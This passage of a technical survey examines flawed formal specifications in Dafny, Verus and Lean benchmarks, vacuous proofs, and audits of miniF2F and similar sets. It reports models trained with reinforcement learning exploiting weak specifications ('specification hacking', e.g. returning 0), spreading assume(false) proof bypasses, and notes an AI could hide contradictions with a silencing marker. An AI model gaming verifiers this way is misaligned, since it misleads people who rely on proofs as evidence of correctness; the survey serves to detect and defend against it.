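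Bursuc and colleagues reduce leakage in Dafny and Verus with ghost functions, which exist only for verification and which running code cannot call. This only partly works, because a model can copy a ghost function's body into an ordinary function. They expect nearly every specification to leak something about how to implement it, and they say its author is responsible for minimizing this.

The specification of another CLEVER task, LC0045, reveals less of the answer. The task concerns a variant of the Fibonacci sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The specification gives rules for which number belongs at which position, rather than a function that computes the sequence. These rules still show how each number depends on the earlier ones, but GPT-5 had to write its own function, which keeps track of four consecutive numbers, and prove by induction that its results follow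 the rules.

### What remained after filtering

The five prompts establish that the model was exploiting flawed specifications, but they are too few to show what share of the 0.581 came from doing so. The other 260 validation tasks could contain many more cases or very few.

Another reason to suspect the original data is that the training run probably included tasks that the published benchmark leaves out. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks add up to 883, exactly the number of Dafny tasks that Bursuc and colleagues generated from APPS before their compilation, formatting and quality checks reduced the set to 677.

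Tan then filtered all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark that had passed these checks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on how faithful the specification was to the description, how much it leaked, and how difficult the task was. The filter removed unfaithful and trivial tasks but allowed a little leakage. It kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing.

The filter kept only 29% of the APPS tasks (196 of 677), compared with 81% of the BigNum tasks (50 of 62), which the benchmark's creators had written from scratch in Dafny. The filter also rejected tasks for being too easy, so the 71% of APPS tasks it rejected didn't necessarily all have faulty specifications. The scores are a single model's judgments.

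On the filtered tasks, the average test reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 at step 120, and fell to 0.097 by the end of training at step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. With the same partial credit as before, a model whose solutions compiled 97% of the time and never verified would also score 0.097. The share of the final model's solutions that verified could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 9.7%.

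The way the model learned helps explain why the cleaner tasks were so hard to train on. If all eight solutions to a task earn the same reward, none of them beats the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that task. Suppose that only verification counts and that each solution has probability p of verifying. The chance that a group of K solutions contains both successes and failures is

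1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With K = 8, this chance is about 94% when p = 0.3 but only 8% when p = 0.01. A task that accepts `r := 0` is easy to solve by luck, so it produces useful groups early. A task that needs a loop with the right invariants may produce only failures for a long time. Flawed specifications can therefore have a large influence on early training even if they are a minority of tasks. Removing them makes a success more meaningful but leaves the model with fewer successes to learn from.

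The drop in peak reward from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the first result was hacking. The second run used tasks from every source in the benchmark instead of only APPS, set a minimum task difficulty, and used a different answer format. Any of these changes could have lowered the reward.

The thesis also reports an improvement on the filtered tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two results differ in several ways. The 9.7% is the 7-billion-parameter model's final reward, which includes partial credit, for one attempt at each task. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts, given Dafny's error messages after each failure. The larger model was also trained with a different reward, which favoured early success. Tan acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

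The extra attempts seem to have contributed little. In 320 logged validation runs, the larger model succeeded 90 times, 87 of them on the first attempt. The feedback may still have helped during training by improving the model's first attempts. But the larger model and the new reward could also explain the improvement, and the experiment cannot separate the three effects.

### Misconduct or a faulty task

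*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* calls these solutions "specification hacking", which suggests that the model did something wrong. But in the thesis's code-generation tasks, the specification is the only statement of what the program is for. One could therefore argue that a trivial program that meets the specification is a correct answer, and that whoever wrote the specification is responsible for the problem.

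Bursuc and colleagues describe models on their own benchmark as "correctly giving trivial solutions when the specs were weak" and regard the faulty tasks as valid tasks that differ from the intended ones. This seems right for LC0033. Models in the main experiments received neither a description in words nor the example tests, and the Lean file called the function simply `implementation`. A model could guess that the author wanted to sort a list and remove duplicates, but nothing it received required that.

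Cowbell Packing is a less clear case because the prompt described the problem in words. A human programmer who read the description would know that returning 0 did not solve the problem. On this reading, the words state the task and the formal specification is a check on the work, so passing the check without doing the task is a kind of cheating.

But this is misconduct in the ordinary sense only if the model recognized that 0 was the wrong answer, and the thesis has no evidence that it did. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, whether or not the model understands why it scored well. To help settle the question, researchers could ask the trained model whether its program solves the problem described in the prompt. They could also pair the same description with a complete specification and see whether the model can write the real algorithm.

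Bursuc and colleagues added descriptions in words to the prompts for Verina, another benchmark of verified programs, and found no statistically significant improvement. On the Dafny versions of the tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 76.4% to 68.8%. This could happen if the descriptions led it to attempt the intended programs, which are harder to verify, but several models improved slightly. The experiment counted only whether the proof checker accepted a solution, so it doesn't show whether descriptions discourage trivial solutions.

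The evidence supports blaming the task for LC0033. For Cowbell Packing, the specification was faulty, and the reward made matters worse because it depended only on the formal part of the task, which gave the model no reason to follow the description. Better specifications are needed whichever reading is right. Even if the model had written a correct packing algorithm, the proof would have shown only that the result was at least zero, which is also true of the program that returns 0.

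### Systems that learn from their own specifications

In those two examples, someone else supplied the specification. A system that writes specifications and then learns from the ones that pass can create the flaws it benefits from.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus, including their specifications and proofs. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, proposes translations and revises the ones that fail. The system stores successful translations and shows some of them to the model as examples in later rounds. The model's weights never change, but it imitates the examples, so a flawed translation that gets stored can lead to more of the same kind.

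The system therefore filters the translations that Verus accepts. Fixed rules search for known bypasses, and a language model compares each translation with the Dafny original. To detect weak specifications, a third filter, the exploit model, receives only the translated specification and tries to satisfy it with a very simple program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts the simple program, the system discards the translation. This filter would catch a specification like the one in LC0033.

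When Aggarwal and colleagues removed all three filters and ran the system on 100 programs, it appeared to translate a large share of them. Most of the gain came from `assume(false)`. The model first used it in one program, which became an example for later rounds, and soon used it everywhere. The main failure was therefore a proof bypass rather than a weak specification. Trivial specifications and translations with small gaps also appeared, but the paper gives no counts for them. It also reports no separate tests of the filters, so the contribution of the exploit model is unknown.

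However, the finished collection includes many weak specifications. It contains 247 translated programs and 579 exploit pairs, each consisting of a specification and a simple program that Verus accepted for it. Several pairs may come from the same original program, so 579 is not a count of faulty translations.

The exploit model can err in both directions. It would reject the Farm-area task, where the simplest program is also correct. It could also miss a specification that requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the values in the input, but doesn't forbid duplicates. A program that returns the empty list fails this specification whenever the input isn't empty, but one that sorts the input and keeps the duplicates passes. Mutation tests, which check whether a specification rejects slightly wrong programs, are better suited to finding such gaps.

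Models that learn to write specifications for existing code have a similar incentive, because a specification that requires very little is easy to verify. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for Dafny specifications that were consistent with the given code, and the model exploited this by writing weak ones. To counter this, the paper added a reward based on the logical subset relation, which provides a way to compare specifications by strength.

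*SpecRL* (2026) explains that the incentive is so strong because a trivial specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that fails. A model may learn to write trivial specifications and then need many training steps to move away from them. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for annotations such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. No input satisfies the precondition `requires false`, so a program with it meets any postcondition. Withholding reward for such annotations would not be enough to catch the `ensures r >= 0` of Cowbell Packing, because that postcondition rules out some outputs.

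## Assumptions that nothing can satisfy

A text search can find `requires false`, but most unsatisfiable preconditions are harder to spot because each part looks reasonable and only the combination is impossible. For example, a Dafny method might require that an array's elements be in strictly ascending order and that two of them be equal. No array meets both conditions, so the method meets any postcondition, even `ensures false`.

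A statement of the form "every x that satisfies P also satisfies Q" is false only if some x satisfies P but not Q. If nothing satisfies P, the statement is true whatever Q is. Logicians call this vacuous truth. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is vacuously true, and so is "no even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square". A proof checker can't simply treat vacuous truth as an error, because some correct proofs rely on it. For example, a sorting method should be correct on the empty array, where "no element is larger than a later one" holds because there are no elements.

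Inside a proof, impossible assumptions show up as a contradiction, and a contradiction proves everything. Suppose the assumptions imply both A and not-A, and let B be any statement:

1. A is true, so "A or B" is true.
2. Not-A is also true, so "A or B" can't be true on account of A.
3. Therefore B is true.

The argument does not depend on B, which could be the correctness of a sorting method or the claim that 0 = 1. Lean's `exfalso` tactic supports this kind of argument by replacing the goal with `False`.

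### One theorem or every theorem

How much damage a contradiction does depends on where it is. A theorem has its own hypotheses, H, and a conclusion, C, and relies on a set of axioms, Γ, that it shares with other theorems. The proof checker confirms that C follows from Γ and H together.

If the axioms Γ are consistent but no case satisfies the hypotheses H, the theorem is vacuously true, but other theorems that rely on Γ are unaffected. If Γ itself is inconsistent, every statement whose proof can use those axioms is provable, and so is its negation. A proof of `sort_correct` would then be no evidence that the sort is correct, even if the theorem's statement looked perfect.

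Existing proofs that don't use the bad axioms are still sound. In Lean, users can identify these proofs with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. This is much harder in Dafny and Verus, where a solver searches for the proof and may use any fact available to it.

### A period of zero

In their audit of Lean benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues work through an unsatisfiable hypothesis from an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem, from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. A finite, nonempty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist.

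The Lean version represents the infinite word as a function W on the integers. Slightly simplified, its hypotheses about N are:

```lean
(hN  : 2 ^ n < N)
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The third line is meant to make N the minimal period by ruling out every smaller one. But N′ can be 0, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and `Function.Periodic W 0` means that W(z + 0) = W(z) for every z, which is true of every function. The hypothesis is therefore false for every positive N, whatever the word is.

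A proof of the theorem now takes three steps. Since n is at least 1, N is greater than 2, so 0 is less than N. The third hypothesis then implies that 0 is not a period of W. But 0 is a period of W, so the hypotheses contradict each other and the conclusion follows. Lean's kernel correctly accepted a model-generated proof, printed by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that takes these steps and never deals with ubiquitous words.

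Each of the three hypotheses is satisfiable alone. Even the faulty one is vacuously true when N = 0, because no natural number is less than 0. Only the first hypothesis excludes N = 0. A tool that tested the hypotheses one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong.

Restricting N′ to positive numbers, which a mathematician reading the English problem takes for granted, repairs the hypotheses. The word that repeats aab forever then satisfies all of them with n = 1 and N = 3, because it has period 3 but not 1 or 2. CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

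### Preconditions that almost nothing satisfies

The precondition `requires a.Length == 0` from the sorting example is satisfiable, since the empty array meets it. A test for contradictions will therefore not flag it, even though it excludes every array that needs sorting.

Hypotheses that contradict each other in every intended case may still hold in a trivial one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example of contradictory premises in a theorem about positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ. The informal problem also sets aₙ₊₁ = a₁, closing the sequence into a cycle. The Lean version declares n + 1 numbers, requires them to be strictly increasing, and requires the last to equal the first. This is impossible for n ≥ 1, but the hypotheses they print don't exclude n = 0, where there is only one number and both conditions hold. A tool that looked for a satisfying case would find this one and report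 no contradiction, even though the theorem covers none of the cases in the original problem.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *VerusEval* about how often each fault occurs. They had language models write Verus specifications and proofs for 762 programming tasks, then used Verus to try to prove that each precondition was false for every input. This succeeded for only about 0.1% of the 7,081 accepted files they examined. They also tried to prove that each generated precondition allowed every input that a reference specification allowed, which failed for roughly 610 files, or 9%. Some of those preconditions may be fine, because Verus can fail to prove something true, but narrow preconditions were probably much more common than impossible ones.

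Known valid inputs are a better test for narrowness. Wang and colleagues took specifications that were equivalent to the reference and narrowed their preconditions by adding a condition or tightening one, such as changing n ≥ 0 to n > 0. They kept a narrowed version only if Verus confirmed that it excluded some valid input and still allowed another. All 394 versions they kept were therefore satisfiable, so a test for contradictions would have missed them. But 391 of them excluded at least one of the known valid inputs the team tried. Those inputs included boundary values, which helps explain why the test caught such small changes.

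The edits were artificial, so the detection rate may not carry over to mistakes models make on their own. The method also needs valid inputs from a source other than the specification under test. If the same AI system supplies both, it can choose inputs that fit its precondition.

### What callers reveal

An impossible precondition can go unnoticed even though verified callers must prove a method's precondition. A caller can prove an impossible one only if the caller's own assumptions are also contradictory. If a verified program actually runs the call, the arguments it passes satisfy the precondition.

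The same protection exists in mathematics. To apply the faulty CombiBench theorem to a particular word, someone would first have to prove that 0 is not a period of that word. Nobody can, so the theorem can't lead to a false conclusion about any word. In a library that people use, somebody will eventually notice that a vacuous theorem is useless.

But nobody applies a benchmark theorem after the prover gets credit for proving it. Much verified code is in a similar position, because the programs that call it are unverified. Compiled Dafny code doesn't check preconditions at run time, so a Python program can call it with arguments that violate them. If a method has the precondition `requires false` and always returns 0, the Python program will receive 0. A test might show that 0 is the wrong answer, but the call itself won't reveal that the precondition was impossible.

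An AI system that also writes a method's callers can give them the same impossible precondition, but it cannot do this for code that has to accept real inputs. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the preconditions of methods that unverified code can call.

Contradictions can also travel from a method to its callers. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give this example, shown here with shorter names:

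```dafny
function {:axiom} Find(xs: seq<int>, x: int, lo: int, hi: int): (i: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < |xs| && 0 <= hi < |xs|
  ensures lo < i < hi
  ensures xs[i] == x

method CallFind() {
  var xs := [42, 43];
  var i := Find(xs, 47, 0, 1);
  assert xs[i] == 45;
}
```

`Find` should return the position of x between `lo` and `hi`. It has no body yet, so Dafny assumes its postconditions hold. The call meets the precondition because 0 and 1 are both valid positions in the list. But the first postcondition then requires an integer strictly between 0 and 1, and none exists. Dafny gives no warning by default and uses this contradiction to prove that the list contains 45 at position i, although the list contains only 42 and 43.

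Dafny would reject any attempt to implement `Find`, because no program can satisfy its specification. The contradiction is dangerous only while the function has no body.

### How axioms enter

The postconditions of a function without a body work as axioms. Unproved facts can get into a file in several other ways.

The most direct way to introduce such assumptions is to declare them as axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a checker for user-declared axioms on five benchmarks and found 199 in ProverBench, which has 325 problems, and none in the other four. They count these as mechanically certified faults, but the checker only detects that an axiom was declared, not whether it is false or contradicts anything. One of their examples is the axiom that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1. This is true, because 1 + a is positive and −a is greater than −(1 + a). Adding a true axiom cannot make a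 consistent theory of the real numbers inconsistent.

Even a true axiom can spoil a benchmark problem, though. If the axiom states the result to be proved, or the hard part of it, the prover can cite the axiom instead of proving the result. A false axiom is worse because it can make every problem in the file provable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend banning axioms from benchmark files, which avoids deciding which ones are true.

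Unfinished proofs are a less obvious source of contradictory assumptions. When a Lean theorem has `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean still makes the theorem available to later code. A prover could then cite it as if it were proved and, if it is false, derive a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` for open problems, because it checks that the statement is well formed without making it available to later proofs.

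A Lean proof can also depend on an axiom that its author never typed. The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by compiling and running a program, and it relies on an axiom that the program's answer is right. Compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False` this way. `#print axioms` lists this axiom, along with declared axioms and any use of `sorry`. A scoring program can therefore reject all of them by allowing only the standard axioms, as SafeVerify does. This check doesn't catch an impossible hypothesis, because a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement and not an axiom.

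In program verifiers, an assumption that nothing can satisfy usually comes from an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier treat a fact as true from that point in the program onwards. The templates that Bursuc and colleagues supply for Verus put `assume(false)` and a placeholder result such as 0.0 in functions that the model has yet to write. If a model left the `assume(false)` line in place, the function would verify even though the model hadn't written it. *DafnyBench* (2024) shows a program with `assume false` for which Dafny reports "3 verified, 0 errors", the same message as for a genuine solution.

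Dafny also has an `expect` statement, which it assumes during verification but checks when the program runs, so a false expectation stops the program. An `expect` statement can still make a verification result look stronger than it is. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system for generating code through Dafny, with Claude Opus 4.7. The system's prompt expressed example tests as `expect` statements. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples. But 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the code terminates, but had only assumed the expected test results.

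Finally, the verifier's own axioms can be inconsistent. Dafny uses background axioms to describe sequences, memory and other features to its solver, and these axioms are part of every proof. According to *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (extended version)* (2021), Dafny's axioms for sequences in June 2008 were inconsistent, and nobody noticed for more than a year.

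### What a search can settle

A proof of `False` from a set of assumptions shows that they are inconsistent, and a concrete case that satisfies them all shows that they are consistent. A search that finds neither leaves the question open, however long it runs.

Suppose a method requires positive integers x and y with x² = 61y² + 1. Trying every y up to a million finds no solution, and an automatic prover may not find a contradiction either. The precondition is still satisfiable, and its smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Although these values are hard to find, anyone can check them by multiplication.

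Practical tools make much shorter searches. Ammanamanchi and colleagues check for vacuous theorems by using Lean's automatic tactics for linear arithmetic and simplification to look for a contradiction in the hypotheses. These tactics easily find the contradiction between x < 0 and x > 0. They might miss the one in the CombiBench problem, which depends on choosing N′ = 0 in a hypothesis about every smaller N′.

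Wang and colleagues label each attempt to show that a precondition can never be satisfied as proved, rejected or unresolved, and only "proved" is conclusive. "Rejected" means that Verus finished without finding a proof, and "unresolved" usually means that it ran out of time. Their figure of 0.1% is therefore a minimum, though impossible preconditions would be common only if the attempts had missed many contradictions.

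The inconsistent sequence axioms in Dafny show how a search can miss a real contradiction. A solver such as Z3 can't try every value in a quantified axiom, so it applies the axiom only when it finds an expression that matches a given pattern. Given the sequence axioms alone, it found no matching expressions, so it never applied the axioms or reached the contradiction. A program that contained matching expressions could still have led the solver to the contradiction.

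### Replacing the conclusion with false

A simple test for vacuity is to replace the conclusion with something impossible and see whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof did not depend on the original conclusion.

Hardware engineers developed this idea for model checking, which explores the states of a finite model of a circuit to determine whether a property holds. A typical property is that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A circuit in which no request ever occurs has this property, but the absence of requests is probably a mistake. In 1997, Beer and colleagues published a method for detecting such cases. Under the definition in *LASA* (2025), a circuit satisfies a property vacuously if it satisfies the property and some part of the property has no effect on the result. To test a part, one replaces it with "true", then with "false", and compares the results.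 With "false" in place of the grant, the property can hold only if no request ever occurs, so a circuit that still passes satisfies the original property vacuously.

A model checker works on a finite model, so it can in principle always reach an answer. It can also produce an "interesting witness", an example of the circuit satisfying the property in a meaningful way, such as a request that receives its grant. For theorems about all integers or all programs, neither an answer nor a witness is guaranteed. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the hand-written checks and test suites used to accept AI agents' work have no automatic vacuity test.

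Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to mathematics in *DeepSeek-Prover*. They used a language model to translate competition problems into Lean and trained the model on the proofs it found. Some of the translations had contradictory hypotheses. One assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z, and that tan θ = 2√3, and concluded that θ = 5π/3. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, and this contradiction proves the conclusion, even though tan(5π/3) is −√3. Changing "every z" to "some z" would have left the hypotheses contradictory, because z² = −1 and z³ = −1 together imply z = 1.

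To remove such statements, Xin and colleagues replaced each conclusion with `False` and asked the model for a proof. If it found one, they discarded the statement. They call this hypothesis rejection. This and a filter for statements the model rated as poor left 712,073 formal statements from an initial 869,659 informal problems. They don't report how many statements each filter removed.

The test catches only contradictions that the model can find at the time. A later, stronger version might find one that the filter missed, and would then learn from an empty proof. Xin and colleagues also had the model try to prove both each statement and its negation, but this step could not make up for the filter's misses because it stopped as soon as one attempt succeeded. If both attempts keep the same contradictory hypotheses, both can succeed, and running them until both did would expose the contradiction.

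Program verifiers have a version of the test, called smoke testing, which inserts `assert false` at various points in a program. If the verifier can prove one of these assertions, either the assumptions at that point are contradictory or the program can never reach that point. Smoke testing requires many extra proofs and can produce a lot of warnings about harmless code.

### Tomb and Joshi's method for Dafny

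Tomb and Joshi get similar information from the original proof. Dafny's solver assumes that the program violates its specification and tries to derive a contradiction. When it succeeds, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the facts it was given that is enough to produce the contradiction. Anything outside the core was unnecessary for the proof.

To make the core useful, they attach a true-or-false label v to each assumption and each goal in the program. If Q stands for everything that remains to be proved afterwards, the formulas are:

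- for an assumption P: (v ⇒ P) ⇒ Q
- for a goal P: v ∧ P ∧ Q

The solver also receives the fact that every label is true. Without that fact, it could set an assumption's label to false, which removes the assumption, or a goal's label to false, which makes the goal impossible to prove. If the proof doesn't use the fact that a goal's label is true, it would also have worked with `false` in place of the goal, so the goal was proved vacuously. One proof can test every goal this way.

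In `CallFind`, the solver derives a contradiction from the promise of an integer between 0 and 1 alone, so it doesn't use the label on `assert xs[i] == 45`. Dafny then warns that it proved the assertion "using contradictory assumptions".

Tomb and Joshi ran the method on four collections of Dafny code: two Amazon Web Services encryption libraries, a private project, and Dafny's standard library. It produced 707 warnings across 22,792 proof goals. Of these warnings, 537 concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which are untidy but don't make a proof vacuous. The table shows the causes of the other 170, except for two missing from the published breakdown.

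| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency in Dafny's background axioms | 69 |
| Proof or specification code for impossible cases | 40 |
| Intentional proofs by contradiction | 31 |
| `assume false` | 17 |
| Run-time tests of facts already proved | 9 |
| Unreachable program code | 2 |

The most serious fault was in Dafny itself, whose background axioms about newly created objects in memory were inconsistent. This affected one of the encryption libraries, and the Dafny developers have since fixed it. Most of the other causes were deliberate or harmless, although each `assume false` replaced a proof that somebody had found too difficult. The paper does not examine AI-written code separately, and a model rewarded for passing the verifier might produce a very different mix of causes.

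The method adds little time to most proofs but much more to a few. The median time per proof changed by between −4% and 6%, while total time rose by between 20% and 73%. Tracking the labels also made some proofs harder to find, and failures across the four collections rose from 6 to 28. Smoke testing worked on only one collection, the private project, where it took about 30% longer than the new method and produced 2,897 warnings, compared with the new method's 78.

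A proof can be meaningless even when there are no warnings. The solver may return a larger core than necessary, and that core can include a goal's label even when the assumptions are contradictory. Dafny also lets programmers mark an assertion with `{:contradiction}` to silence the warning for an intentional proof by contradiction, and an AI system that writes the file could use the same marking to hide a contradiction on purpose. A reviewer who relies on these warnings should also search for that marking.

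Dafny can sometimes detect a precondition that is too narrow, but not when it matters most. Tomb and Joshi show that Dafny reports a precondition as unnecessary if the proof doesn't use it. If somebody added `requires a.Length == 0` to the selection sort, Dafny might flag it, since the sort works on every array. But Dafny would not flag it on the method that does nothing, because the proof that the method's output is in order uses the precondition.

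## Misformalized benchmark problems and the provers trained on them

Researchers train and compare provers on large collections of formal statements. Some of these statements have impossible assumptions, like the CombiBench problem about periodic words. Many more are false or leave out part of the original problem. These errors distort the scores that laboratories report and may affect what provers learn.

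### From an informal problem to a benchmark

miniF2F is one of the most widely used benchmarks for provers. It contains 488 problems, mainly from competitions that range from the American AMC to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each with an informal and a formal version. Half of the problems form a test set. The other half form a validation set, which developers often reuse for training. Among the other benchmarks, ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, and FormalMath has 5,560 problems that range from olympiad to undergraduate level.

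In the usual test, a prover receives the formal version and passes if Lean accepts its proof. Any mistake in the formal version therefore carries over into the score.

Writing formal statements by hand is slow, so larger collections rely on autoformalization, in which a language model translates informal statements into formal ones. The largest example here is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO with help from a geometry program. According to Nature Asia (2025), it trained on 80 million autoformalized statements, far too many for people to check.

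Lean rejects a translation with faulty syntax or types, but it doesn't check whether the meaning has changed. One of its convenience features can also hide mistakes, because with it on, Lean may treat a misspelled variable name as a new variable and accept the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off for benchmarks.

Published accuracy figures for autoformalization can be far too high. The translator Herald had a reported accuracy of 97% on miniF2F, as judged by a language model. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), Lean experts checked Herald's translations and put the figure at about 66%. For the translator Kimina Autoformalizer, the language model's figure was 98% and the experts' was about 89%.

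*SemantEq* (2026) reviewed pairs of Lean statements that people had labelled as matching and changed 102 labels to "not equivalent". The original labels were not necessarily mistakes, because people had compared each translation with the informal problem, while *SemantEq* compared it with a reference translation, which could itself be wrong.

### How different errors affect a score

A false statement lowers scores because no prover can prove it. A common cause of false statements is that Lean's arithmetic always returns a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined or needs a larger number system. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing a real number by zero also gives 0.

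Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a FormalMath problem that falls into the subtraction trap. Let M be the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 and N the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The task is to show that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout:

```lean
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
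```

For b below 4, b² is smaller than 4b, so Lean replaces the difference with 0.

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same expression in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The set M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1. In Lean, N contains neither 1 nor 2, so it is a proper subset of M. The Lean statement is false because it claims the reverse.

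A statement can also be false because a library function has an unexpected definition. In one miniF2F problem, a real number r satisfies ∛r + 1/∛r = 3, and the task is to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version uses r to the power 1/3 for the cube root. For negative r, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines this power as the real part of a complex power, which is half the cube root of |r|. This creates an extra solution at r ≈ −143.55, for which r³ + 1/r³ is about −2.96 million. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement has a counterexample. After they corrected the statement, Kimina-Prover, a trained prover released in 2025, solved the problem.

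Weaker statements tend to raise scores. A 2000 AMC problem asks for the maximum of A·M·C + A·M + M·C + A·C, where A, M and C are nonnegative integers that add up to 12, and the answer is 112. The original miniF2F statement requires only a proof that the expression is at most 112, which would also be true with 113 in place of 112. A prover does not have to show that any values reach 112.

Some weak statements are trivial to prove. One ProofNet exercise is to show that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version does not require p to be a prime divisor, so a proof can take p = 1 and use the subgroup that contains only the identity, which is normal in every group. A vacuous statement also raises a prover's score if the prover finds the contradiction in its assumptions.

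A formal statement that merely differs from the original problem may be easier or harder to prove. Two releases of miniF2F contain different versions of a 1962 IMO problem. One requires √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) to exceed 1/2, and the other requires the square root of that difference to exceed 1/2. The solutions differ, and neither version is obviously easier.

A single problem can contain one error that makes the claim too strong and another that makes it too weak. On a forum for Lean users, Voss (2025) pointed out such a case in ProverBench. The informal problem claims that for every real number α there are infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q with |α − p/q| < 1/q². This is false for α = −2, because the left side is more than 2 and the right side is at most 1, so an exact translation would also be false. The Lean version also doesn't require the pairs to be different. For positive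 α, this removes the hard part of the theorem, because a prover can use the same pair every time, with q = 1 and p equal to α rounded up.

A missing hypothesis is sometimes harmless. One ProofNet exercise is to find, for a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space V, a subspace that meets the map's null space only at zero and has the same image as V. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", so it is more general than the exercise and not a faithful translation. It is still true, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the theorem fails without the hypothesis. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees that the null space has a complement even in infinite dimensions, and any complement is a subspace of the required kind.

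### What the audits found

According to Ospanov and colleagues, the developers of Kimina-Prover fixed five miniF2F problems that were unprovable because of errors. Ospanov and colleagues then checked the whole benchmark by hand. They found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen statements were unprovable, 13 of them in the test set. They classed another 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified, meaning the translation had significantly altered the goal.

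Some of these classifications are debatable. A 1990 AIME problem asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

The original Lean version assumes that the three denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because the informal problem does not state them, and they count the original as simplified. But writing 1/(x² − 10x − 29) already assumes that the denominator isn't zero. Without the assumptions, the Lean statement also covers cases where a denominator is zero, in which Lean evaluates that fraction as 0. The statement remains true only because the other two fractions don't cancel in those cases.

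The corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, comes in two versions. The simplified version, v2s, gives the answer in both the informal and the formal statement. The competition version, v2c, is closer to what contestants saw because it lists the options for multiple-choice problems and leaves the answer blank where they had to find it themselves.

The competition version shows that a logically weaker statement can be harder to prove. "X is 2 or 4 or 6" follows from "X is 2", but a prover that receives only the list of options has to work out which one is right. Leaving blanks for the answer also creates a new loophole. A 1997 IMO problem is to find all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x. The Lean version leaves the solution set undefined and requires a proof that a pair satisfies the equation exactly when it is in that set. A prover could define the set as "all pairs that satisfy the equation",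 which would make the proof immediate. Whoever scores the benchmark has to check the answer as well as the proof.

Mistakes remain even after this much checking. In the paper's example of a 2021 AMC problem, the informal answer options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the corrected Lean statement lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues covered far more material by using automatic checkers instead. They examined 13 releases of five benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which they describe as mechanically proven. Neither number is a count of faulty problems, since the releases overlap (seven are versions of miniF2F) and one statement can produce several findings. Most findings are also only warnings that a subtraction, division or similar operation might return an unintended value. The AIME equation without its three assumptions could trigger such a warning even though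 the statement is true. Of the 398 proven findings, 199 are the ProverBench axioms, which are not necessarily false, and 79 are counterexamples.

The checkers reported three counterexamples in each version of miniF2F-v2, but Ospanov and colleagues say they have proofs of all its theorems. A theorem can't have both, so either one team is wrong about these items or the two teams examined different files.

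There are multiple releases of miniF2F, and papers often don't say which one they used, so two provers' published scores may be based on different statements.

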